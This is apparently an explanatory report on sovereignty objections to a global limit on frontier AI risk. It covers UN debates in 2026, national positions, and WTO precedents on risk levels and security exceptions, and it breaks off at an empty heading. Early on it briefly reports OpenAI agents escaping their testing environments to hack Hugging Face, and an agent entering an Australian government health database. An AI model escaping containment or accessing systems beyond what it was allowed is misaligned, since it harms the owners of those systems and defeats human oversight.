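# Sovereignty objections to a globally fixed tolerable level of frontier AI risk

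## What a global risk limit for frontier AI would be and where states stand on it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe can build them, but a serious accident or misuse could hurt people anywhere. Some governments and researchers therefore want states to agree on a global risk limit, which is a tolerable level of catastrophic risk from these models that is meant to bind all states. Other governments answer that each state should decide for itself how much risk to tolerate.

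The dispute became central to diplomacy in September 2026. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two incidents caused much of the alarm. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During the week of the debate, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

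### What it means to fix a tolerable level of risk

A tolerable risk level is the amount of risk that an authority decides to allow. Dams, airlines and AI laboratories always carry some risk, so an authority that permits them accepts some chance of disaster, even if it never states that chance. For example, Dutch legislators set this level for dikes as a yearly probability of flooding for each stretch, and the regional water boards build the dikes to meet it.

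For a limit to work, someone has to do three separate tasks. The first is to estimate the risk, meaning the probability that a year of frontier development ends in mass death. This is a question of fact, though the answer is very uncertain at present. The second is to decide how much of that risk is tolerable. Measurement cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what people hope to gain from the technology and how they weigh steady benefits against a rare disaster. The third is to enforce the limit by inspecting developers and stopping those who exceed it.

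Sovereignty objections mainly concern the choice of a tolerable level and its enforcement, and less often the estimation of risk. The General Assembly has already created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres says gives every government the same body of evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But estimation is also open to some dispute. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If he is right, the estimates are too poor to base a limit on, whoever sets it.

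Suppose states agree that the total chance of an AI event that kills a million people must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. States A and B each carry out half of all frontier development. A has 4% of the world's people and B has 17%, close to the shares of the United States and China. All other states together have 79%. The risk limit and the development shares are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

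A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of an event that kills a million people allows an average of 100 deaths a year. If the deaths fell evenly across the world's population, 4 would be in A, 17 in B and 79 in states that build no frontier AI. Each person's yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 80 million, which most people would ignore. But the chance of at least one such event over a century is about 1%, and it would kill a million people at once. Whether the limit is strict or lax depends on whether one gives more weight to the small risk to each person or to the chance of a million deaths at once.

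The limit in the example is a total, so A and B have to share it, for instance at 1 in 20,000 each. If each instead adopted 1 in 10,000 as its own national limit, the world would face a risk of about 2 in 10,000, double the agreed level, yet both governments could truthfully report that they had kept to 1 in 10,000. A global limit is therefore different from identical national limits, and it needs a rule for dividing the total among states. A third state that wanted to start frontier development would have to get its share from A or B.

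A global risk limit can fail even if every state accepts it, because states may estimate the risk differently. Suppose states A and B agree that the risk from A's laboratories may be no higher than 1 in 20,000. If A's experts estimate that risk at 1 in 100,000 and B's experts estimate it at 1 in 1,000, the two governments will disagree about whether A has breached the limit.

Nobody can measure these probabilities the way engineers measure water levels, because no AI event of this size has happened. A limit would therefore probably rely on a proxy. One option is a capability threshold, a defined ability that triggers agreed duties once a model shows it, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon. Another is the amount of computation used to train a model. Stauffacher (2026) proposes combining the two in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the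 ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. His binding rules would apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and that also show abilities well beyond the earlier state of the art. The lower figure is ten times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Stauffacher concedes that fixed computation figures become a worse proxy as algorithms become more efficient, so he wants regular reviews. A proxy also makes the choice of tolerable risk harder to see, because whoever sets the threshold in effect decides how much danger to allow below it without having to name a probability.

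### What sovereignty means in this dispute

Three elements of state sovereignty matter here: equality, non-intervention and consent to be bound. Under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, all members have the same legal standing. Article 2(7) denies the UN authority to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures that the Security Council takes under Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty creates duties only for the states that have agreed to it.

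No treaty could therefore impose a risk limit on the United States or China against their will. The Security Council could in principle try, but both countries hold a veto there, as do Russia, Britain and France. So when a government invokes sovereignty against a global risk limit, it is usually giving a reason for refusing consent and telling other governments not to press it, rather than seeking legal protection from a treaty it has not joined.

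What counts as a domestic matter can change, though speeches on sovereignty can make it sound fixed. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised in 1923 that whether a matter lies solely within a state's jurisdiction depends on the development of international relations. Once two states have made a treaty on a subject, neither can claim to the other that the subject is purely its own affair. A treaty on frontier AI could therefore move it out of the domestic sphere, but only for the states that sign.

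The popular phrase "sovereign AI", as governments and vendors use it, often refers to something other than the sovereignty that a global risk limit would affect. Stauffacher separates three claims made under that name: infrastructure sovereignty, which is national control over data centres and cloud services; capability sovereignty, which is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home; and regulatory sovereignty, which is the right to set national rules. A global risk limit would restrict the right to set rules and constrain states that want to train their own frontier models, but it would not affect who owns infrastructure. A country could accept or reject the limit whether or not it owns the data centres on its soil. Politicians do not always distinguish these claims. Kratsios moved within a few sentences from the right of each people's representatives to legislate to an ecosystem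 "built on sovereign infrastructure", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The closest thing to a proposal for a global limit is a joint appeal from two small states. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026.

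The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in all regions access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Finally, they ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

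Testing, evaluators and incident reports all serve to estimate risk. Only the request for an institution comes close to setting and enforcing a tolerable level, and the signatories ask states only to explore the idea. If a model crosses a threshold, they want only a meeting of states, which would then have to decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

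The published list has 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries, possibly because Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so the appeal is not purely Western. The United States, China, Britain, France, Russia, India, Japan and Brazil are not on it.

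The two leading developer states, those where frontier AI is built, thus stayed out. Most signatories govern affected states, which are exposed to risks from models that others build. In the example above, they belong to the 79%. Most of them would lose little in the short run from a limit on frontier development, so their support is weaker evidence that the limit is fair than support from A or B would be.

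A missing signature does not always mean opposition. Two days after the launch, France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to make rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to a Chinese-language dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards, the Associated Press reported (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

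France also had to explain why the subject was the Council's business. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. This bears on sovereignty because the Charter lets the Council override a state's authority over its domestic affairs when there is a threat to the peace.

### The American and Chinese answers

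At the same meeting Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using President Donald Trump's preferred word for AI. He welcomed international dialogue but said it must not drift towards global governance. The representatives of the American people would legislate for Americans, he said, and other countries should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios also said his government already works with frontier laboratories on testing new capabilities, coordinates the repair of security flaws and has clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. The American position is therefore compatible with a good deal of risk estimation, but not with anyone outside the country choosing the tolerable level or enforcing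 it.

Trump gave a different reason. In late September, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel through which each country can alert the other to high-risk AI incidents. When reporters asked about deeper cooperation, Trump answered, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times. Kratsios's argument is about who may speak for a people and would hold even for a country in last place, whereas Trump's would lose its force if the American lead shrank. An outsider cannot tell which matters more in Washington, but a negotiator would want to know, because a change in the AI race could sway a government that acts on Trump's reason but not one that acts on Kratsios's.

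China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, instead asked for the UN to serve as the main channel of AI governance, for a stronger voice for developing countries and for the early creation of a global framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Yet he too appealed to sovereignty, saying that every country has the right to choose its AI technologies, products and services according to its own needs and the market. The Irish Times interpreted his complaint about exclusive "small circles" as aimed at Pax Silica, an American effort to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. On 24 November he raised sovereignty again, telling the Council that China opposes using technological advantage to violate that of other states, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

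Kratsios sees a global regulator as the danger to sovereignty, while Fu sees a technologically stronger state as the danger. Fu's view makes China easier to bring into negotiations, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit. A consensus framework gives every participant a veto over the risk level it sets, so Beijing gives up little by supporting one until a specific level is proposed. In Xinhua's reports of his two speeches, Fu neither named a level of risk nor offered to let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories.

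Russia's view of who decides was closer to the American one. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide at the national level how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭.

Some days later Singapore, which had signed the Call, suggested a compromise. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the one for climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on an aim and a forum, and set specific limits later. The 1992 climate convention committed its parties to prevent dangerous interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. Treaty law had no temperature goal until the Paris Agreement of 2015, which still let each country choose its own emission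 cuts. An AI convention that followed this precedent could win wide support fairly soon but leave the tolerable level of AI risk undecided for decades.

### From Shenzhen to December 2026

Positions had changed little when the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies met in Shenzhen in November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," Trump told them on 19 November (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" and said that the bad elements needed very careful management. Xi, meeting him that day, asked for closer communication and coordination between the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous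 risk" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remark, made on television, is weak evidence of a commitment, but it suggests that the United States objects less to common rules than to rules from a body it does not control.

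Calls for a common approach continued through the autumn. Governments including those of the Netherlands and Canada issued a declaration in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. On 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight. At a summit in Barbados he called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris text, according to France's president, Emmanuel Macron,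 who wanted to make market access conditional on agreeing to its principles. This would let importing states enforce them without a global regulator. On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global safety agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

The United States meanwhile continued with its national approach. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets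 the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have proposed a numerical limit, either as a probability of harm or a capability threshold. The most ambitious official texts call on states to start discussing a framework or to explore an institution. Governments are thus arguing about the principle of a limit before anyone knows what a specific one would require. American laboratories may well already meet a limit that most states would accept, or the signatories of the Call may well split among themselves if they had to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

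Opponents of a global risk limit raise five objections: each state has a right to choose its own level of risk; national security is for each state to judge; a limit set now would hold back developing countries; voters could not remove the officials who made the decision; and rivals would cheat. Supporters mainly reply that harm from frontier AI crosses borders, so a state that chooses a level of risk for itself also chooses it for others, and that joining an international regime is a way for a state to use its sovereignty rather than give it up.

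## The claim that each state should choose its own level of risk

How much risk is worth running depends on what people stand to gain and what they fear, and both differ from country to country. In the earlier example, states agreed on a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills a million people. On average, that risk would kill little more than one person a year in a country of 100 million. A poor country that size might save 1,000 lives a year if frontier AI improved diagnosis and made drugs cheaper, so its government could reasonably accept the limit or ask for a looser one. A rich country with good hospitals might save only 10 lives a year, and its people might worry more about a million deaths at once. The two governments could agree on every estimate and still want different limits without either being mistaken.

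No measurement can settle a disagreement about how much risk to tolerate, so a global body would have to favor one people's answer over another's or adopt a compromise that no people chose. People within a single country disagree too, but they already share a government that settles such disputes.

Letting each state choose its own limit also makes mistakes easier to find. Around 1960, West Germany and Britain allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative, while American regulators withheld approval. Thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs, nearly all of them outside the United States. If a single world regulator had approved the drug, the damage would have been wider and the cause harder to spot. Comparison can also expose excessive caution. France built nuclear reactors while Italy closed its own, so Italians can see what they lost by being cautious. If a single global limit were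 too strict, there would be no less cautious country to compare with.

This last argument is weaker for catastrophes than for medicines. Suppose one state runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another a risk of 1 in 10,000. The chance that neither has a disaster in twenty years is about 98%. Observers would probably see the laxer state benefit sooner and would learn little about whether it was running ten times the risk. Governments comparing the two would then have reason to become laxer until the first disaster, which could also kill people in the stricter state. States could still learn from each other's near misses and find out which tests and audits work, but they could also do that under a global limit if each chose its own way of meeting it.

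### The American version

The fullest current statement of the claim is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech given in New Delhi in February. Kratsios said that AI governance must focus on the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described joining international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. At home he wanted rules for particular uses and sectors, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

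Kratsios did not distinguish between how AI may be used and how dangerous a model a laboratory may build. The argument is convincing for uses. India and the United States can have different rules for chatbots in schools, and neither country is worse off for the other's choice. But the argument does not extend easily to how dangerous a model may be, because the needs of people in other countries are then at stake too.

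The State Department was less categorical in June. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not made a final decision. Helberg, who spoke before the attack on Hugging Face, distinguished real-world harms from speculative ones. Cyberattacks are among the harms that a global risk limit would address, so that distinction could shift as incidents accumulate.

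The American offer to other countries is also in tension with local choice. Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, and he offered American systems, promising, "They build it; it's yours." According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration wants to set standards in practice by spreading American technology. A country that ran its hospitals and ministries on American models might own the data centres and write its own rules for using the models, but their safety would still depend largely on decisions in the United States.

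Other governments also make this claim. CSIS reports that when the UN set up its scientific panel and its dialogue on AI, many governments from the Global South stressed sovereignty and wanted states to shape the panel. Many Western governments preferred independent experts. So some states want national control even over how risk is estimated, and this desire is strong among states that build no frontier AI and might be protected by a global limit.

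### How trade law divides the choice

The best legal precedent for the claim comes from trade in food, plants and animals. The secretariat of the World Trade Organization (WTO) explains in a public guide that governments need to keep out unsafe food, but can also use strict health rules as an excuse to protect domestic producers. WTO members addressed both problems in the 1994 *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement).

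The agreement's central term is the "appropriate level of protection", which Annex A(5) defines as the level that a member deems appropriate to protect human, animal or plant life or health within its territory. Many members call this the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note to the definition. This means the same as a tolerable risk level, and each state chooses its own under the agreement.

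In return, states accept duties about the measures they use to reach that level, such as an import ban or an inspection. If another member complains, a WTO panel works through these duties roughly in this order:

1. Under Article 2, a member may take measures that are necessary to protect health. They must rest on scientific principles and sufficient evidence, and they must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail.
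2. Where an international standard exists, members should base their measures on it. Article 3.3 lets them go further if they have a scientific justification or have chosen a higher level of protection.
3. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment to support the measure.
4. Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences between the levels that a member chooses in comparable situations, if those differences discriminate or restrict trade in disguise.
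5. Under Article 5.6, the measure may not restrict trade more than the chosen level requires. A measure fails if another one is feasible, achieves the same level and restricts trade significantly less.
6. Where scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure based on the information available. The member must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

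A panel can therefore strike down a measure for weak evidence or inconsistency, but not because it finds the chosen level too strict. Two early disputes show how much freedom this leaves states.

### The hormone dispute and the close vote behind it

In the 1980s the European Community banned the use of growth hormones in cattle and imports of meat from treated animals. In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995), which sets food standards under two UN agencies, met in Rome and considered residue limits for five of these hormones. The limits would allow treated meat that the Community banned. Delegates approved them in a secret vote, 33 to 29, according to Bevilaqua's *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*. *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, a press release from the environmental law group Earthjustice, also reports seven abstentions.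 Fewer than half of the participating delegations therefore voted for the limits.

Codex limits were only recommendations, and a British minister told Parliament that October that they did not bind member countries (Hansard 1995). But when the United States and Canada challenged the ban, a WTO panel read the SPS Agreement as requiring measures to conform to such standards unless an exception applied. On that reading, a four-vote majority would have largely set the level of hormone risk for every WTO member.

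The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, rejected this reading in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It would not lightly assume that sovereign states had meant to turn recommendations into binding rules. It held that a state's right to set a higher level of protection than the international standard was "an autonomous right", not an exception that the state had to justify. This is the strongest legal support for regulatory autonomy in the dispute.

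Yet the Community lost, because its evidence did not support the ban. The WTO's judges held that a government may rely on another country's risk assessment or on a respected scientific minority, and need not show that the risk exceeds any minimum size. But they required a rational relationship between the measure and the assessment. Several of the Community's studies had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good practice. Others showed a general risk of cancer without examining residues in meat. One expert estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, but he did not base this on his own research on such residues. Many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are likewise expert judgements about the technology in general, and they might fail the same test if a government used them to ban a particular model.

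Another part of the ruling would help a cautious government. The panel had excluded the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones because it considered this a matter of policy, not science. The Appellate Body disagreed and allowed a risk assessment to cover poor practice and weak enforcement, because what matters is the risk people face in the real world. A government assessing frontier AI could therefore include the chance that a laboratory ignores its own safety rules or that thieves steal a model.

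The Community kept its ban after the ruling, and the United States and Canada responded in 1999 with extra duties on European goods, which the WTO had authorised. The Community's members had made this choice collectively. Britain wanted to let farmers use the hormones, but the other governments kept the ban over its sole objection, as The Independent reported. States that had already pooled much of their lawmaking could thus accept a shared level of risk even when outvoted. Codex members had no such union, and in 2012 they split again, by 69 votes to 67, over limits for another veterinary drug. The United States was pleased with the result but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus, according to USDA (2012), the American agriculture department. If advisory limits on drug residues divide states this evenly, a binding limit on AI would be hard to settle by vote.

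### Zero risk, low risk and negligible risk

In the second dispute, Canada challenged Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that a state may choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. It called the choice "a prerogative of the Member concerned" and said that neither a panel nor the Appellate Body could substitute its own level.

The judges decided that a state need not express its chosen level of risk as a number, but that the level may not be so vague that nobody can check the state's measures against it. If the level is too vague, a panel may infer it from the measure in force. Australia had described its level as "very conservative", aiming to reduce risk to very low levels but not to zero. That was precise enough, although a total ban in fact implied zero risk.

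Australia lost on two other points. In its 1996 final report, it discussed 24 diseases but often said only that harm was possible. For diseases that imports might bring in, the WTO's judges required an evaluation, in words or numbers, of how likely the harm was. For contaminants in food, the treaty definition requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm. Governments negotiating a treaty on frontier AI would have to choose between these two tests. A government can describe how a model might help someone build a biological weapon long before anyone can say how likely that is, so the stricter test would rule out many precautionary measures, at least until the evidence improved.

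The ban was also inconsistent. Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that these carried at least as much risk as the salmon. A 1995 draft report had recommended letting salmon in under certain conditions, and the final report reversed this without a good explanation. The panel suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry. *The Weakest Link* (Atik 2004) examines this finding of inconsistency. The finding matters for AI because a government that appeals to its people's values may really be protecting an industry, and comparing how it treats similar risks is one way to find out.

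The third test was whether a milder measure would have been enough. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against Australia because the panel had examined the wrong measure, but it left the question open because the record did not show how much protection the alternatives offered. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules. Canada challenged those too, but a panel upheld nearly all of them, according to Taylor. Australia thus kept its cautious level of protection and changed only the means of reaching it.

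A later dispute over apples showed how much a risk assessment can depend on the number assigned to a word like "negligible". Australian analysts had assessed the chance that apples from New Zealand would bring in pests and diseases. They gave "negligible" events a probability between zero and one in a million and treated every value in that range as equally likely, so the average was 1 in 2 million. At that rate, an illustrative 100 million apples would mean 50 such events. The WTO panel found that this method overstated the likelihood of events that would almost certainly never happen. The Appellate Body's report on the case, *Australia* (2010), upheld the conclusion that Australia lacked a proper risk assessment.

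Frontier AI poses the same difficulty, because people may send a popular model many millions of requests a day. Two governments could both promise to keep the risk from each request "negligible" and still differ a thousandfold in the total risk they allow. A state's freedom to choose its own level of risk means little to other states unless they can tell what level it has chosen.

### Whose risk the precedent covers

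Under the SPS Agreement, a state chooses a level of protection for people, animals and plants within its own territory. Australia's salmon ban cost Canadian exporters sales, but it exposed nobody in Canada to disease. By contrast, a developer state that rejects a global risk limit claims the right to run a risk that falls mostly on others. In the earlier example, 96% of the expected deaths from state A's laboratories would be in other countries.

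A defender of developer states can answer that the benefits cross borders too. Kratsios said in Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. This is a fair point about the overall balance of risks and benefits, but people abroad who decline the benefits by not using the platforms are still exposed to the risk of a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

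The precedent does not establish a global limit either. The SPS Agreement did not require Canada to treat its salmon the way Australia wanted. Exporting states could run their farms and fisheries as they chose, and importing states could refuse the products. Whether a state may impose a risk on people abroad without their consent is a separate question, which depends on the legal duty not to harm other states.

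So the precedent gives affected states a stronger claim than it gives developer states. It lets Norway or Kenya set a stricter level than the United States or China and keep out models that do not meet it. Developer states that rely on the same precedent should also accept its duties, which are to state a level clearly enough for others to check, support their measures with a risk assessment and treat similar dangers alike. In Delhi, Kratsios claimed the right to choose but did not say what level of catastrophic risk the United States had chosen.

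### What affected states could refuse

The SPS Agreement covers pests, diseases and unsafe food, so a government that restricted an AI model would have to defend the restriction under other trade rules and their security exceptions. But Article 4 of the agreement offers a useful design. An importing state must accept another country's different safety measures if the exporting state demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporter must also give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. Applied to AI, this would let a government admit a foreign model only after its own evaluators had tested it, without dictating how the developer made it safe. Macron has similarly proposed tying market access to the principles of the Paris declaration.

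The success of such a system could depend on access to evidence. In the hormone case, the United States and Canada refused to hand over safety studies on MGA, one of the six hormones, because the studies were confidential. The Community therefore had almost no evidence about MGA, and the WTO's judges held that it had no risk assessment to support that part of the ban. AI companies likewise hold most of the detailed evidence about their models. If affected states had to prove the risk without a right to see that evidence, they would often lose for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model was. Article 5.7 would help them somewhat, since a provisional restriction needs less proof, but they would still have to seek the missing information from the companies.

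A harder problem is that border controls stop goods more effectively than they stop the effects of AI. Australia could keep out diseased salmon by turning back the shipment, but refusing to license an OpenAI agent for sale could not protect its health statistics database from that agent. Refusal works against harms from local use, such as bad medical advice or a faulty system in a power station. It does little against a cyberattack from abroad or an engineered virus, and almost nothing against a model that escapes human control in another country's laboratory. Affected states can therefore refuse frontier AI products, and their benefits, more easily than they can avoid the catastrophic risk.

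Importing states could still use market access to pressure developers. If most users of American platforms live abroad, a joint refusal by large importing states could cost the companies substantial revenue, though user numbers are an imperfect guide to revenue because businesses pay far more than people with free accounts. A small country acting alone would lose access to useful tools without changing any laboratory's behavior. Even large markets may hesitate, since Helberg warned in Brussels in April that European rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe with a lasting technological lag, as Nextgov reported. For a refusal to be effective, importing states would need to agree on a common level of risk, and each would then give up part of the freedom that the SPS precedent protects.

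## National security exceptions that states judge for themselves

Suppose a spy inside a rival's laboratory reports that the rival has nearly finished a model that could shut down power grids. The government receiving the report wants to train a stronger model at once, which would break the global risk limit. To persuade an international panel that the danger is real, it would have to disclose what it knows, which might get the spy killed. If the panel wrongly refuses permission, the government's own citizens suffer the attack. Many governments conclude that no outside body should make such a decision, because it cannot see the secret evidence and is not responsible for their people's survival.

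A state that takes this view could still accept a common limit in ordinary times and insist only on the right to set it aside when its security is threatened. Some treaties allow this through a self-judging exception, a clause that lets a state decide for itself, wholly or in part, whether protecting its security excuses it from a treaty obligation.

The objection is convincing where a decision is urgent or depends on secrets. It is less convincing against a later review by people with security clearance, and governments have sometimes interpreted "security" very broadly. In 1975, Sweden restricted shoe imports on the ground that it would need its own shoe factories in a war. The law review article *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) covers this episode in its history of Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty whose rules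 WTO members still apply. States have argued about Article XXI for decades, so its history is good evidence of how a similar clause might work in a treaty on frontier AI.

### The wording of Article XXI

Under Article XXI(b) of the GATT, nothing in the agreement prevents a state from taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception overrides every duty in the agreement, and "any action" leaves the choice of means open. The words "which it considers" give weight to the state's own opinion. Article XX, which covers aims such as public health and morals, uses "necessary" without those words, so a panel decides whether a measure is necessary.

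The action must also fall under one of three headings:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, the raw materials of nuclear weapons and reactors;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment;
- (iii) the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

One neighbouring paragraph lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and another lets it carry out its UN Charter duties to maintain peace. The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain similar exceptions, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) points out, so states can also invoke a security exception for trade in AI services.

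A shipment of chips to a military data centre might count as supplying a military establishment. But a government that let a private laboratory train a more dangerous model would usually have to rely on the emergency heading.

Lawyers disagree about how much the words "which it considers" in the clause let a state decide for itself. They may cover only whether the action is necessary, or they may also let the state define its essential security interests. On the widest reading, the state also decides whether there is an emergency, which leaves a panel nothing to examine.

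### The panel's reasoning in the dispute between Ukraine and Russia

The WTO had existed for more than twenty years before a panel had to choose between these readings. From 2014 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory on the way to Central Asia. Under the 2016 rules, lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had to enter Russia through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and some goods could not cross without an exemption. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the panel had no power to consider the case further because Russia had invoked Article XXI. It did not try to show that the restrictions complied with trade law.

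The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) rejected the argument that a state alone decides whether the security exception applies. It reasoned that the clause's three headings limit a state's discretion, and that they would limit nothing if the state alone decided whether they applied. Outsiders can establish whether a war is going on and whether a state acted during it. The panel also relied on the treaty's purpose. Governments had accepted exceptions to win the widest possible membership, but no trading partner could rely on a duty that lasted only as long as the other side wished.

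The drafting history supported the panel and is awkward for the United States. In 1947 the War Department's representative in the American delegation wanted each state to have sole power to interpret the exception. Other delegates feared that foreign governments would abuse this power, and they won an internal vote. In the negotiations that followed, an American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun".

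The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels count only if they give rise to defence or military interests, or to a need to maintain public order. Relations between Russia and Ukraine easily met this definition, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel added that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can rely on a crisis that it caused.

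The panel left much more to Russia on the remaining points. Essential security interests are narrower than security interests in general and concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people. Each state may in general define its own, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel an ordinary trade interest. It must also describe the interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and the further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give. Russia had been very vague. It described a "hypothetical" country with unrest next door, then pointed to a paragraph on Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine from one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO. The panel found this just sufficient because the conflict was so obvious.

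Finally, the panel asked whether it was implausible that Russia had adopted the restrictions to protect those interests. The restrictions passed this test because they concerned traffic across a border that the conflict had made insecure. The panel left it to Russia alone to decide whether they were necessary, and did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Russia won the case, but the panel rejected its claim that it alone could decide whether the exception applies.

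### The American reading

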